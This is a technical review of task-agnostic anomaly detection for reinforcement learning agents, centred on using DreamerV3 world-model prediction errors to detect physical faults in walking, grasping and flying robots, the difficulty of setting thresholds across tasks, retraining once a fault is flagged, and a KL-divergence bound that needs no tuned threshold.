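# Task-agnostic anomaly detection for reinforcement learning agents, and how well it carries over from one task to another

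## Anomalies, failures and what “task-agnostic” can mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to maximize the total reward over a run. Engineers then use the policy in a robot, a vehicle or a simulator, where it can encounter conditions that were absent from training, such as a worn joint, a dirty lens or a strong wind. The policy still produces actions in these conditions, but without any indication of uncertainty, as Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Anomaly detection therefore adds a second program, the detector, which reads the trajectory, the running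 record of observations, actions and rewards, and raises an alarm when that record stops resembling the training data. A detector is task-agnostic when its designers build in no knowledge of the task or of what can go wrong.

Detecting odd inputs is an old problem in image recognition, where one photograph does not depend on how the classifier labelled the last. An agent's actions, however, affect what it observes next, so small oddities can grow. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that drives over a shelf because the shelf is no longer where it used to be. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, which makes its next situation stranger still. Some oddities cannot be seen in any single observation. If a robot's camera feed lags by half a second, each picture looks ordinary, and the lag can be detected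 only by comparing the pictures with the actions taken in the meantime. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore analyses transitions (a state, the action taken in it, and the state that follows) rather than single states.

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the agent's own uncertainty to detect states unlike those in training. Their agent learned to cross a small grid from the left half to a target in the right half, and they tested it with the two sides swapped. An ensemble, here several estimates of future reward trained on different samples of the data, disagreed more on the swapped grid at every stage of training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, did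 not separate the two grids reliably. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added an alarm threshold computed from the uncertainty on the training data. Two benchmarks appeared the next year. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, corrupted sensors and altered the physics in seven simulated control tasks. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered the physics of two simple pole tasks and corrupted the images of the video game Pong. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for random, adversarial and out-of-distribution states in Atari games. Müller and colleagues objected in 2022 that most such work was really ordinary pattern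 recognition. Zhang's detector judged one observation at a time, and added noise or pictures from another game are easy to spot without considering the order of observations. Müller and colleagues called for anomalies rooted in the environment, such as road workers or unfamiliar traffic signs, and for anomaly detection in reinforcement learning to be treated as a separate problem.

### Anomaly, novelty, unfamiliar state, failure

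As late as 2023, Haider and colleagues found no common understanding of what “out-of-distribution” means in reinforcement learning, and authors still use several related terms interchangeably. The differences between these terms matter when judging whether an alarm was correct.

An anomaly is a brief or lasting departure from the conditions of training, such as a blow to a hovering drone or a bent propeller. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) reserves the narrower term "novelty" for a permanent change, in the observations or in the way the environment behaves, that nobody anticipated during training. The agent may not encounter the change until some time after it occurs. For example, if one aisle of a warehouse gets a slippery new floor, a delivery robot encounters the novelty only when its route leads there.

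An out-of-distribution state is unlike the states in the training data, and it can occur without any change in the world. A drone that trained below three metres and now climbs to ten is out of distribution, even though the air and the motors have not changed. Zhang and colleagues instead define abnormal states relative to the policy, as states beyond its scope.

Failure means that the agent does not achieve the task. It can happen without an anomaly. For example, a robot arm can drop a ball in the same surroundings it trained in because its policy never mastered that grip. An arm with an anomaly, such as a stiff joint, can still complete the task.

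Anomalies also differ in which part of the agent's interaction with its environment they change. The usual formal model of this interaction, the Markov decision process, has states s, actions a, rewards, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, define a sensory anomaly as one that changes what the agent observes but not the dynamics P, and a semantic anomaly as one that changes P. A smudge on a robot's camera lens is sensory because it distorts each image in the same way but doesn't affect the physics of the room. Stronger gravity is semantic because the same push on the same joint now leads to a different next state. For a car, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous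 Systems* (2025) gives nightfall as an example of the first kind and a change in tyre friction as an example of the second.

The vocabulary comes from image classification, where a semantic shift is a change in the labels, such as a new class of object. An agent's data have no such labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues define a semantic shift as a change in the dynamics instead. The feedback loop between agent and environment blurs the division a little. As Danesh and Fern note, a policy that acts on corrupted readings behaves differently, so a broken sensor soon affects the robot's movements as well as its readings.

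How closely anomalies coincide with failures in an experiment depends on how the researchers chose the anomalies. Danesh and Fern avoided changes that make the policy fall or crash soon afterwards, since a crash is trivial to detect and they wanted to test for warnings before it. In their pole-balancing task, the average reward fell from 500 to between 405 and 448, depending on the fault. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro instead tested their detectors on the altered environments in which the trained policy failed. Haider and colleagues expect an alarm when a change is severe enough to hurt the policy's performance, but not when it is so minor that the policy works as before. A detector that reacts to every slight change would do well by Danesh and Fern's standard but be too sensitive by Haider and colleagues' standard.

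### World models

Many detectors compare what happens with what a learned model predicted. Some use a plain dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Others use a world model, which predicts future observations, and often rewards, from the whole history. The best-known world models are those of the Dreamer algorithm. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, DreamerV3. At each step t, a recurrent network summarises the history as a list of numbers, hₜ, computed from the previous history, hidden state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The model then makes two estimates of the hidden state zₜ, a compact code for the present situation. The prior, p(zₜ | hₜ), uses only the history, while the posterior, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), also uses the current observation xₜ. A decoder reconstructs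 the observation from hₜ and zₜ, and another network predicts the reward. Training brings the decoded observations and predicted rewards closer to the recorded ones. It also brings the prior and posterior closer together by reducing their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they agree. To predict several steps ahead, the model uses its prior in place of the missing observations, and the policy chooses an action for each imagined state. A detector can measure how far the decoded predictions are from the real observations, or how far the posterior moves from the prior when a real observation arrives.

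### From scores to alarms

Either measurement yields an anomaly score, a number Aₜ at each step that is higher when the situation looks less like the training data. An alarm is raised when the score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of normal steps that raise an alarm, and even a rate that sounds small can make a detector useless. At one per cent per step, if the steps were independent, fewer than one in a hundred normal runs of 500 steps would finish without a false alarm. Danesh and Fern's detectors raised alarms on roughly a tenth of all normal steps, which they considered far too many for practical use. Some authors count false alarms by episode (one run of the task from start to finish) instead. Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for false alarms in one per cent of anomaly-free episodes, which is much stricter than one per cent of steps.

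Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomalous step scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose two anomalous steps score 3 and 5, and three normal steps score 1, 2 and 4. The anomalous step scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

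A detector can get a high AUROC without detecting the fault. In the agent-environment loop, a learned model's errors often rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong. Test faults start partway through and last to the end, so the late steps are also the anomalous ones. Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free runs as anomalous and found that eight of their fifteen detectors could apparently tell the two parts apart. Their matched-time AUROC cancels out this shared drift by comparing the score at each step of a faulty run with the score at the same step of a clean run that started from the same random seed.

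Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm after it, which AUROC does not measure. If no alarm comes, Nasvytis and colleagues record the delay as the maximum episode length, so an average delay can mix slow detections with misses.

An alarm need not wait for a single large score. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses over time. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write it in this form:

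Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − m − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

Here m is the average score under normal conditions and k is a small allowance, the slack, that keeps ordinary fluctuations from piling up. The maximum with zero stops a quiet stretch from building up credit against later trouble. The detector raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a limit. Take made-up scores with m = 1.0, k = 0.1 and a limit of 1.0, and let an anomaly begin at step 3:

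| Step | Score Aₜ | Aₜ − m − k | Sum Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at step 6, a delay of three steps. A plain threshold of 2.0 on the single scores would not have raised an alarm at all. But the sum takes time to build up, so a brief shock that produces only one moderately high score may never push it over the limit.

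### How general is general?

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, keep a robot's DreamerV3 world model running after training and monitor its prediction errors. They write that their method “does not require any task-specific knowledge and is thus universally applicable”. But a score that uses no task knowledge may not give a detector that works everywhere. Several claims of very different strength lie between the two, and it helps to number them.

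1. The score uses no task knowledge. The average gap between predicted and observed sensor readings is such a score, since nothing in the formula refers to a goal or to a list of faults. Reading the formula is enough to check this.
2. The same recipe works when engineers refit it to each task. They train one world model for a walking robot and another for a drone, and each detects faults on its own task.
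3. The same settings and threshold work too, so that nobody has to adjust the detector by hand when the task changes.
4. One trained detector works on tasks it has never seen, with no refitting at all.

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Minecraft, and it learned them all with a single configuration. For a learning algorithm, that corresponds to levels 2 and 3. But DreamerV3 trained on each task it learned, so the result doesn't imply that a world model trained on Minecraft can predict a robot's joints. A detector would need that kind of transfer to reach level 4.

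The argument from level 1 to a universal alarm rests on five assumptions. (A) When something changes in or around the robot, the change shows in the data the detector receives. (B) The detector's model is accurate wherever the policy is competent, so the score stays low while all is well. (C) The model's error rises where the policy is not competent. (D) A high score means that the task is at risk. (E) Someone can set the threshold without knowing the task or the fault. If all five hold, the same alarm works for a walking robot with a broken knee and a drone in a gale.

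Condition A depends on the sensors as much as on the method. If the sensors record only a robot arm's positions and speeds, an overheating motor doesn't show up in the data until the arm begins to move differently.

B and C sound alike, but they guard against opposite errors. If B fails, the detector raises alarms when the policy is coping well, and if C fails, it stays silent when the policy cannot cope. Domberg and Schildbach justify both by pointing out that Dreamer trains its world model and policy at the same time on the same data. They therefore assume that a noticeable prediction error coincides with an observation too unfamiliar for the policy to handle. They add that this type of world model is essentially an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and that autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. Mittag and colleagues describe a case in which C would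 not hold, where an agent is displaced into unfamiliar territory but each single transition remains perfectly predictable. For example, a drone carried far from its training area still falls at the usual rate, so its fall is still predictable.

Domberg and Schildbach are themselves cautious about D. They say that a prediction error need not mean danger or misbehaviour, and that somebody has to interpret it, if possible with knowledge of the task. For example, a car's steering might deserve more weight than its speed, because sideways errors are harder to correct. Müller and colleagues likewise call it a misconception that all anomalies are dangerous. But they also give the example of a self-driving car on a motorway that passes the first signs of a forest fire. The fire may have no bearing on the drive, but the operator would still want to hear about it.

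Researchers disagree most openly about E. Nasvytis and colleagues set the limit of their CUSUM rule from normal episodes alone. They record the highest value the sum reaches in each episode and choose the limit that 99 per cent of the episodes stay below. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that choosing a threshold requires at least implicit foreknowledge of the anomalies that can occur, which they think the definition of a novelty rules out. Both have a point, because normal data can fix the rate of false alarms, but how many anomalies the detector misses at the same limit depends on the anomalies.

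The levels require different assumptions from this chain. Level 1 concerns only how the score is built, so it requires none of them and does not guarantee that the score works. Level 2 requires A, B and C to hold on each task after refitting, though an engineer may still choose the threshold for each task using example faults. Level 3 also requires E. From level 2 upwards, D is required if the alarm is meant to warn of failure and not merely of change. Level 4 requires the same assumptions as level 3, but B and E become much more demanding. Even if the policy performs a new task very well, B requires accurate predictions on a task from which the detector's model has no data, and E requires one threshold to suit errors whose normal size on that task nobody has measured.

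## Prediction error in a DreamerV3 world model: walking, grasping and flying

A DreamerV3 agent needs its world model only during training, when the policy is trained on trajectories that the model generates. Once the policy is good enough, engineers usually discard the model. Domberg and Schildbach's monitor, which they call universally applicable, keeps the model running alongside the finished policy to make predictions.

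### How the monitor computes its error

At each step t, the world model takes in the current observation and imagines the next n = 16 steps without further sensor readings, using actions from the policy. For each imagined step, it predicts an observation x̂ and a reward r̂. Hafner and colleagues also use 16-step imagined trajectories in training, so the model predicts equally far ahead during and after training.

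When 16 real steps have passed, the monitor compares the predictions made at step t with the recorded observations x and rewards r:

e_obs(t) = (1/n) × Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, summed over i = 1, …, n

e_rew(t) = (1/n) × Σ |r̂ₜ₊ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ|, summed over i = 1, …, n

A robot's observation is a list of readings, each with its own prediction error. Domberg and Schildbach mostly track the average of these errors, smoothed over time. For camera images, the difference between predicted and real pixels gives a heatmap that shows where the unexpected event is. They suggest that the robot could make an emergency stop once the error passes a threshold.

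The error responds gradually because the monitor must wait for each forecast's outcome before scoring it. Suppose something hits a drone at step 240. The forecast made at step 224 covers 16 steps, and the blow affects only the last one. The blow affects all 16 steps of the forecast made at step 239, but the monitor cannot finish scoring that forecast until step 255. Forecasts made after the blow start from the drone's new position and speed, so they can be accurate again. A brief blow therefore makes the error rise and then fall, whereas a lasting change, such as stronger gravity, can keep making new forecasts inaccurate.

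Even a perfect world model would have some prediction error. DreamerV3 samples each action from the policy's probability distribution, so the real agent may act differently from the imagined one.

### Four tasks

Domberg and Schildbach trained DreamerV3 agents on several tasks, using the small version of the model and mostly default settings. They then abruptly changed something while an agent was performing its task.

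Their first task, Walker-walk, comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. A two-legged figure has to walk to the right. For 500 steps under normal conditions, the smoothed observation error stayed at or below about 2, and the reward error was negligible. The experimenters then raised gravity by 50 per cent. The figure dropped to its knees and kept getting up and falling again, and the observation error rose with each fall. The reward error also rose clearly, because the figure could no longer keep the posture and speed the model predicted. The heights of the torso and left leg departed from their predictions, but some other readings, such as the horizontal position of the right foot, did not.

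In Manipulator-bring-ball, a simulated arm picks up a ball and holds it at a target. During the first 100 steps, the arm found the ball, gripped it and carried it to the target. The model's prediction error peaked at about 1.5 in this period, although nothing was wrong, then settled at about 0.4 once the ball was in place. At step 480 the experimenters tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, so that the same command turned the joint further, as a faulty actuator might. The forearm began to swing around the target, the ball rattled between the fingers, and the error more than doubled, to about 1.0. The elbow's rotational velocity showed the largest mismatch, and the fingertip sensors registered rapid contacts that the model had not predicted. Readings from the base and the wrist hardly changed.

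Domberg and Schildbach also tested the method on images, using LunarLander. A force pushed a spacecraft up and to the right as it descended towards its landing site. The model predicted that the descent would continue, and the heatmap showed the gap between the predicted and real positions. Later predictions gradually caught up with the real position, until the craft had drifted so far to the right that it vanished from the predicted images. Domberg and Schildbach give no error values for this test, and they advise against simply averaging the pixel differences because the average may not match what a person would see as different.

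The last task was to fly a 600-gram quadcopter around the corners of a square with one-metre sides. In simulation, the prediction error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden push at step 240 sent it above 0.5. It returned to normal once the drone had regained its balance. In the real test, somebody pushed the drone with a broomstick at about step 205. The predictions were less accurate there even before the push, because the simulator only approximates the real drone, but the push still produced a clear peak in the error. The drone's vertical speed lagged behind the prediction throughout the flight, probably because the real drone climbs more slowly than the simulated one. The reward error was less informative. It rose slightly in simulation and fell slightly in the real test, because the reward depended on the drone's position relative to its next waypoint.

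For the quadcopter, Domberg and Schildbach left the previous action and the coordinates of the next two waypoints out of the observation error. The choice is sensible, but it requires knowing what each value in the observation means. While moving the policy from the simulator to the real drone, they also used the prediction errors to quickly find flipped coordinate axes and delayed sensors, a use they had not planned.

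The evidence consists entirely of individual runs in which the error visibly rises after a change. Domberg and Schildbach do not report what share of faults the monitor detects or how often it raises false alarms, and they never set and test the threshold for triggering the emergency stop. They say they could not distinguish some changes from noise, but do not say how many. The experiments therefore give level 2 limited support by showing that the same method, refitted to each task, can produce a visible response to a fault.

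### Do the model and the policy fail together?

Domberg and Schildbach do not test their shared-data assumption, since they do not measure whether the error predicts a lower return, the total reward in a run. In Dreamer, the connection is closer than shared data because the policy learns only from trajectories that the world model generates, starting from recorded situations (Hafner and colleagues). The policy therefore has no obvious way to learn to act well where the model is wrong.

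But a model and a policy trained on the same data need not make the same errors, because the model learns to predict every reading, while the policy learns to choose actions that earn reward. The policy also receives a new observation at every step and can correct itself, whereas a 16-step forecast is not corrected along the way. In Domberg and Schildbach's own quadcopter test, the blow made the forecasts wrong, but the policy rebalanced the drone and kept flying. The arm's error was highest before the fault, while the policy was successfully picking up the ball. Both cases go against assumption B, that the model is accurate wherever the policy is competent.

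Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, that accurate one-step predictions do not always go with good control. They use *objective mismatch* to mean training a model to predict well in the hope that it will also help the agent act well. This matters for a monitor, which has to work when the environment changes. According to the thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often tolerable while the task stays the same but becomes critical after such a change.

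In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3 and two other kinds of world model on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and reaching for a target with a two-link arm. They started each model from a real observation, gave it the recorded actions and compared its predicted hidden states with those the encoder inferred from the real observations. A score of 100 per cent means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On the cart and pole, DreamerV3 scored 95 per cent after 10 steps and 82 per cent after 30 when it received exact positions and speeds. With images, it scored only 64 per cent after 10 steps, yet DreamerV3 agents that worked from images still earned high rewards. The finding held when each agent generated its own test trajectories, so unfamiliar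 situations do not explain the poor predictions. Assumption B is therefore more plausible for a robot that uses joint sensors, like the Walker, than for one that uses a camera.

A detector can work with a model that is always somewhat wrong if the error is steady, because an engineer can set the threshold above it. On the cart and pole, however, the errors grew with speed, so a detector could flag an ordinary fast movement as a fault. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also examined a single model trained on 30 tasks with another algorithm, TD-MPC2. Across those tasks, the quality of its 30-step predictions did not correlate significantly with reward.

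Assumption C concerns the opposite case, in which the policy fails and the error should rise. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) reports a test of a published DreamerV3 model for Walker-walk on floors with different amounts of friction. Over longer stretches, a statistic of the figure's movement changed with friction in the physics simulator but not in the model's imagined rollouts, even just after the model had received five observations from the altered floor. This could help a detector, because the forecasts continue as if the floor were normal while the real movement departs from them. But over 16 steps, the horizon of Domberg and Schildbach's monitor, the statistic did not change with friction in either the simulator or the imagined rollouts. The monitor's error is a different measure from this statistic, so the result only suggests that 16 steps may be too few to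 reveal some faults.

A large prediction error can also be irrelevant to the task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Half of the numbers describing the world matter for this task, and the rest describe distractions such as a colour or a wandering object. Two models had almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the agent reached its goal in 97 per cent of runs when the errors were in the distractions and in 37 per cent when they were mostly in the numbers that matter. Over 55 models, total error had only a weak rank correlation with success (−0.25, where −1 would mean that success always fell as error rose), while error in the relevant numbers had a correlation of −0.84. Relevance depended on the task, and errors in the colour became harmful when the colour decided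 which of two goals was the right one. An attempt to estimate relevance from a learned model did not work well. A plain average over all readings, such as e_obs, cannot separate relevant errors from irrelevant ones.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) reports an even weaker connection on a navigation task and a pushing task, with a rank correlation of 0.024 between prediction loss and success. The correlation rose to 0.62 when the measure was how well the model predicted whole trajectories in the region the planner could reach. This supports Domberg and Schildbach's choice of longer forecasts in the situations the agent actually meets. But all these correlations are between models, whereas a monitor compares different moments under a single model. Total error may rank models poorly and still rise when a robot gets into trouble, as it did for the Walker.

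### Why one threshold does not fit every task

Even if the error always rose at the right moment, somebody would have to decide how high is too high. The approximate values that Domberg and Schildbach give for the smoothed observation error show why one number cannot serve all their robots:

| Task | Normal operation | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | up to 2 | rises with each fall |
| Arm, picking up the ball | peak of 1.5 | no fault at this stage |
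| Arm, holding the ball | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Quadcopter, simulated | below 0.25 | peak just over 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.4 would detect the push on the quadcopter. The same threshold would raise false alarms on the Walker, whose error reaches about 2 when nothing is wrong. A threshold just above 2 would avoid those but miss both the push and the broken elbow. Even within the arm's single task, any threshold low enough to detect the elbow fault, where the error is about 1.0, would also raise an alarm when the healthy arm picks up the ball, where the error is about 1.5.

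Part of the difference comes from units. Recording a joint's speed in degrees per second instead of radians per second would make its contribution to e_obs 57 times larger, although the robot would move exactly as before. Hafner and colleagues faced a similar problem in training because sensor values differ greatly in size between tasks. They pass the readings through the function symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which leaves small values almost unchanged and shrinks large ones. The formula for e_obs has no such step. Adding one would reduce differences in scale, but some tasks would still be harder to predict than others.

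Suppose a sensor's prediction errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, and the detector raises an alarm whenever an error is larger than 0.3 in either direction. On a task where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is three standard deviations from zero, and 0.27 per cent of normal steps trigger an alarm. On a task where the standard deviation is 0.3, the same limit is only one standard deviation from zero, and about 32 per cent of normal steps trigger an alarm. A normal run of 500 steps would therefore produce one or two false alarms on the first task and about 160 on the second.

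The obvious reply is to rescale. If engineers divide the error by its normal standard deviation on each task, a limit of three gives the same false-alarm rate everywhere. The cost is that a fault of a given size becomes harder to detect where the normal errors are large. Suppose a fault shifts the average error by 0.4 on both tasks:

| Standard deviation of normal errors | Limit | False alarms, share of normal steps | Alarms, share of faulty steps |
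|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.27% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 32% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 (rescaled) | 0.27% | 5% |

Rescaling gives the detector the same false-alarm rate on both tasks, but not the same ability to detect the fault. On the second task, the detector raises too many alarms before rescaling and misses the fault on 95 per cent of steps afterwards.

Rescaling also requires fault-free runs of every new task before the detector can be used, so it cannot reach level 4. It could still reach level 3 with a fixed rule such as three standard deviations, because nobody has to adjust the rule by hand. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) describes a method of this kind, with a separate model for each task and a separate limit for each reading. Each limit is the largest error found in normal runs, and engineers can add a tolerance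 to avoid false alarms, though this makes the method less sensitive to real failures. If Domberg and Schildbach set the limit for the arm's average error this way, it would be at least 1.5, and the detector would miss the elbow fault.

Another option is to let the threshold move during operation. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) proposes such a threshold for machinery whose error changes with operating conditions. It follows gradual drift but ignores sudden large errors when it updates. This would help with a robot that slowly changes speed, but a fault that develops just as slowly could be mistaken for drift. In *EWAM* (2026), a system that corrects a robot's actions while the robot works, the moving threshold includes terms for abnormal contact and for a grip that has closed on nothing. The system treats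 a grasp as empty when its confidence in the grasp exceeds 0.85 but the measured force is below 0.15 newtons. These terms suit a robot that handles objects but would not apply to a drone, so the threshold is no longer task-agnostic.

Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can limit the false-alarm rate under stated conditions, and Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid a tuned threshold by comparing the world model's own estimates with each other. Neither approach strengthens a weak signal, and Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that their signal, the average prediction error across all readings, can be weak. A global change such as stronger gravity tends to cause small errors in many readings, whereas a local fault causes a large error in a few. If one of 24 readings is suddenly wrong by 1.2, the average error rises by only 0.05. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual readings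 or groups of them. That would make local faults easier to detect, but each reading or group would need its own limit, and more limits mean more chances of a false alarm.

Someone still has to interpret the prediction error, whichever readings it comes from. When there is no task knowledge to interpret it with, Domberg and Schildbach propose feeding the errors back to the agent and training it to react to them.

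### Retraining when the error rises

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses the same two errors to decide when an agent should start learning again. The forecasts now run 15 steps ahead. The program keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of each error and reports a change when either error is more than three standard deviations from its mean. DreamerV3 then resumes its normal training on new data only, because data from before the change may reflect different physics. Retraining ends when the errors, the reward and several internal training measures have settled.

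The experiments used three robots. In ten runs with the Walker, the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint was halved. The Walker was walking again within 10,000 steps, about two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped occasionally and earned slightly less reward than before. The second robot was a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged machine common in research and industry. The three actuators in its right hind leg were slowed to a third of their speed. Over nine runs, its gait became stable again after about 5,000 steps on average, or four minutes. In one reported run, the measures never settled and the program eventually stopped.

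The third robot was a one-tenth-scale model car that had learned to drive in a simulator. When they moved the policy to the real car, the observation error surged and the car drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving became stable after roughly 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and it matched its simulated reward after about 40,000 steps. They then pulled socks over the rear wheels. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20 per cent, but the average observation error hardly changed. Only the error in one reading, the car's angular velocity, showed a significant peak. They had described this weakness a year earlier, and here they measured the loss of reward that came with it. Assumption C failed for the averaged error, since the policy got worse while the score stayed low.

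The three-standard-deviation rule can handle robots whose errors differ in scale, because each robot supplies its own baseline. But it depends on the robot being healthy while the baseline forms. Domberg and Schildbach do not report how often the rule raises false alarms. If the errors were Gaussian and independent from step to step, each error would trigger a false alarm on 0.27 per cent of steps, or about once every 19 seconds for a car that takes 20 steps per second. However, each error is an average over overlapping forecasts, so false alarms would tend to cluster.

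A false alarm does more harm when it triggers retraining than when it only gives a warning. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how discarding old data affects an agent's return. They continued training DreamerV3 on the Walker, either with all its past data or with only the latest 10,000 transitions. After the actuators' strength was permanently halved, discarding old data raised the average return from 177 to 323. It lowered the return from 481 to 290 when the strength switched back and forth, because the discarded data would have become useful again, and from 936 to 735 when nothing had changed. That last loss comes from discarding data continually, so it is only a rough guide to the harm from one false alarm.

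Yang and colleagues also distinguished detecting a change from responding to it correctly. In all five runs, their detector, which compares the robot's actions with the resulting joint speeds, found the permanent change one episode after it occurred. Their rule for choosing which data to keep picked the better option in only three of those runs. When they used prediction error instead, giving less weight to old data that the current model predicted badly, the return after the permanent change was 163, no better than with all the data.

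Outside the laboratory, an agent also needs a reward signal to retrain and to compute the reward error. Domberg and Schildbach's car could compute its reward from its speed and its collisions with the track boundary. Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, point out that a robot in space often cannot measure its reward. They retrained DreamerV3's model of how the damaged robot moves, kept its reward predictor fixed, and trained the policy on the predicted rewards. In simulations of a rover with a locked wheel, a spacecraft that had lost three of its 12 thrusters, and an arm with a bent screwdriver, performance partly recovered at first but then became unstable and declined, particularly for the spacecraft and the arm.

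Retraining is also the wrong response to a disturbance that is already over, such as the blow from the broomstick. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction errors to correct the model's forecasts without retraining it. One correction reacts quickly and loses half its strength in about three steps, while the other builds up slowly and persists. A bump should mostly affect the first, and a heavier load should affect both. In simulation, the corrected forecasts had errors 16 to 34 per cent lower than those of the strongest rival method. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the original model unchanged, but learns a correction from three episodes of new experience. This raised a real robot's success rate from almost zero to 90 per cent after a shift in the centre of mass, and to 100 per cent after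 a change in friction. Both methods use prediction errors without having to decide whether an alarm is justified.

Domberg and Schildbach's retraining program does have to make that decision, and also decide when the robot has recovered. They argue that when to stop depends on the robot's situation. A factory inspection robot with a damaged joint may only need to limp to a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover on another planet has to keep learning even at some risk to itself. Learning by trial and error also means repeating mistakes before avoiding them, which they say rules it out for many real uses. For judging recovery, they recommend task-specific criteria, such as whether the robot can keep its balance.

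## A test without a tuned threshold: the KL bound on world models

Domberg and Schildbach's retraining program computes its limits from each robot's recent errors, but someone still had to choose three standard deviations. Domberg and Schildbach found a threshold sufficient because both errors they measure stay largely flat in normal operation, and they refer readers to Zollicoffer and colleagues for a different approach. The detector that Zollicoffer and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 has no threshold to tune. It uses one world model to make four estimates of the same hidden state and raises an alarm when an inequality between them fails. If the inequality held in normal operation on every task and failed whenever something changed, it would satisfy assumption E, that someone can set the threshold without knowing the task or the fault.

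### Four estimates of one hidden state

Zollicoffer and colleagues built the detector mainly on DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, with images as observations. Its hidden state z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The detector uses the model's prior and posterior, and it obtains two more estimates by giving the same networks an empty history, h₀, instead of the real one:

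| Estimate of z | History | Current image |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | real | yes |
| Prior | real | no |
| Image-only estimate | empty | yes |
| No-input estimate | empty | no |

The no-input estimate is the same at every step, because its only input is the empty history.

The detector compares these estimates by their KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes i,

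KL(P, Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i)).

The divergence is never negative, and it is not symmetric, so KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) can differ.

The derivation starts from a related quantity, the cross-entropy H(P, Q) = −Σ P(i) ln Q(i), which is the average penalty for predicting Q when the outcomes follow P. It equals H(P) + KL(P, Q), where H(P) is the entropy of P, the penalty that remains even if the prediction is perfect. Zollicoffer and colleagues ask how much closer the current image alone brings the model to the posterior than no information at all. They measure this as a difference of two cross-entropies, in which the entropy of the posterior cancels:

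H(posterior, no-input) − H(posterior, image-only)

= [H(posterior) + KL(posterior, no-input)] − [H(posterior) + KL(posterior, image-only)]

= KL(posterior, no-input) − KL(posterior, image-only)

This difference becomes the limit for the anomaly score:

KL(posterior, prior) ≤ KL(posterior, no-input) − KL(posterior, image-only)

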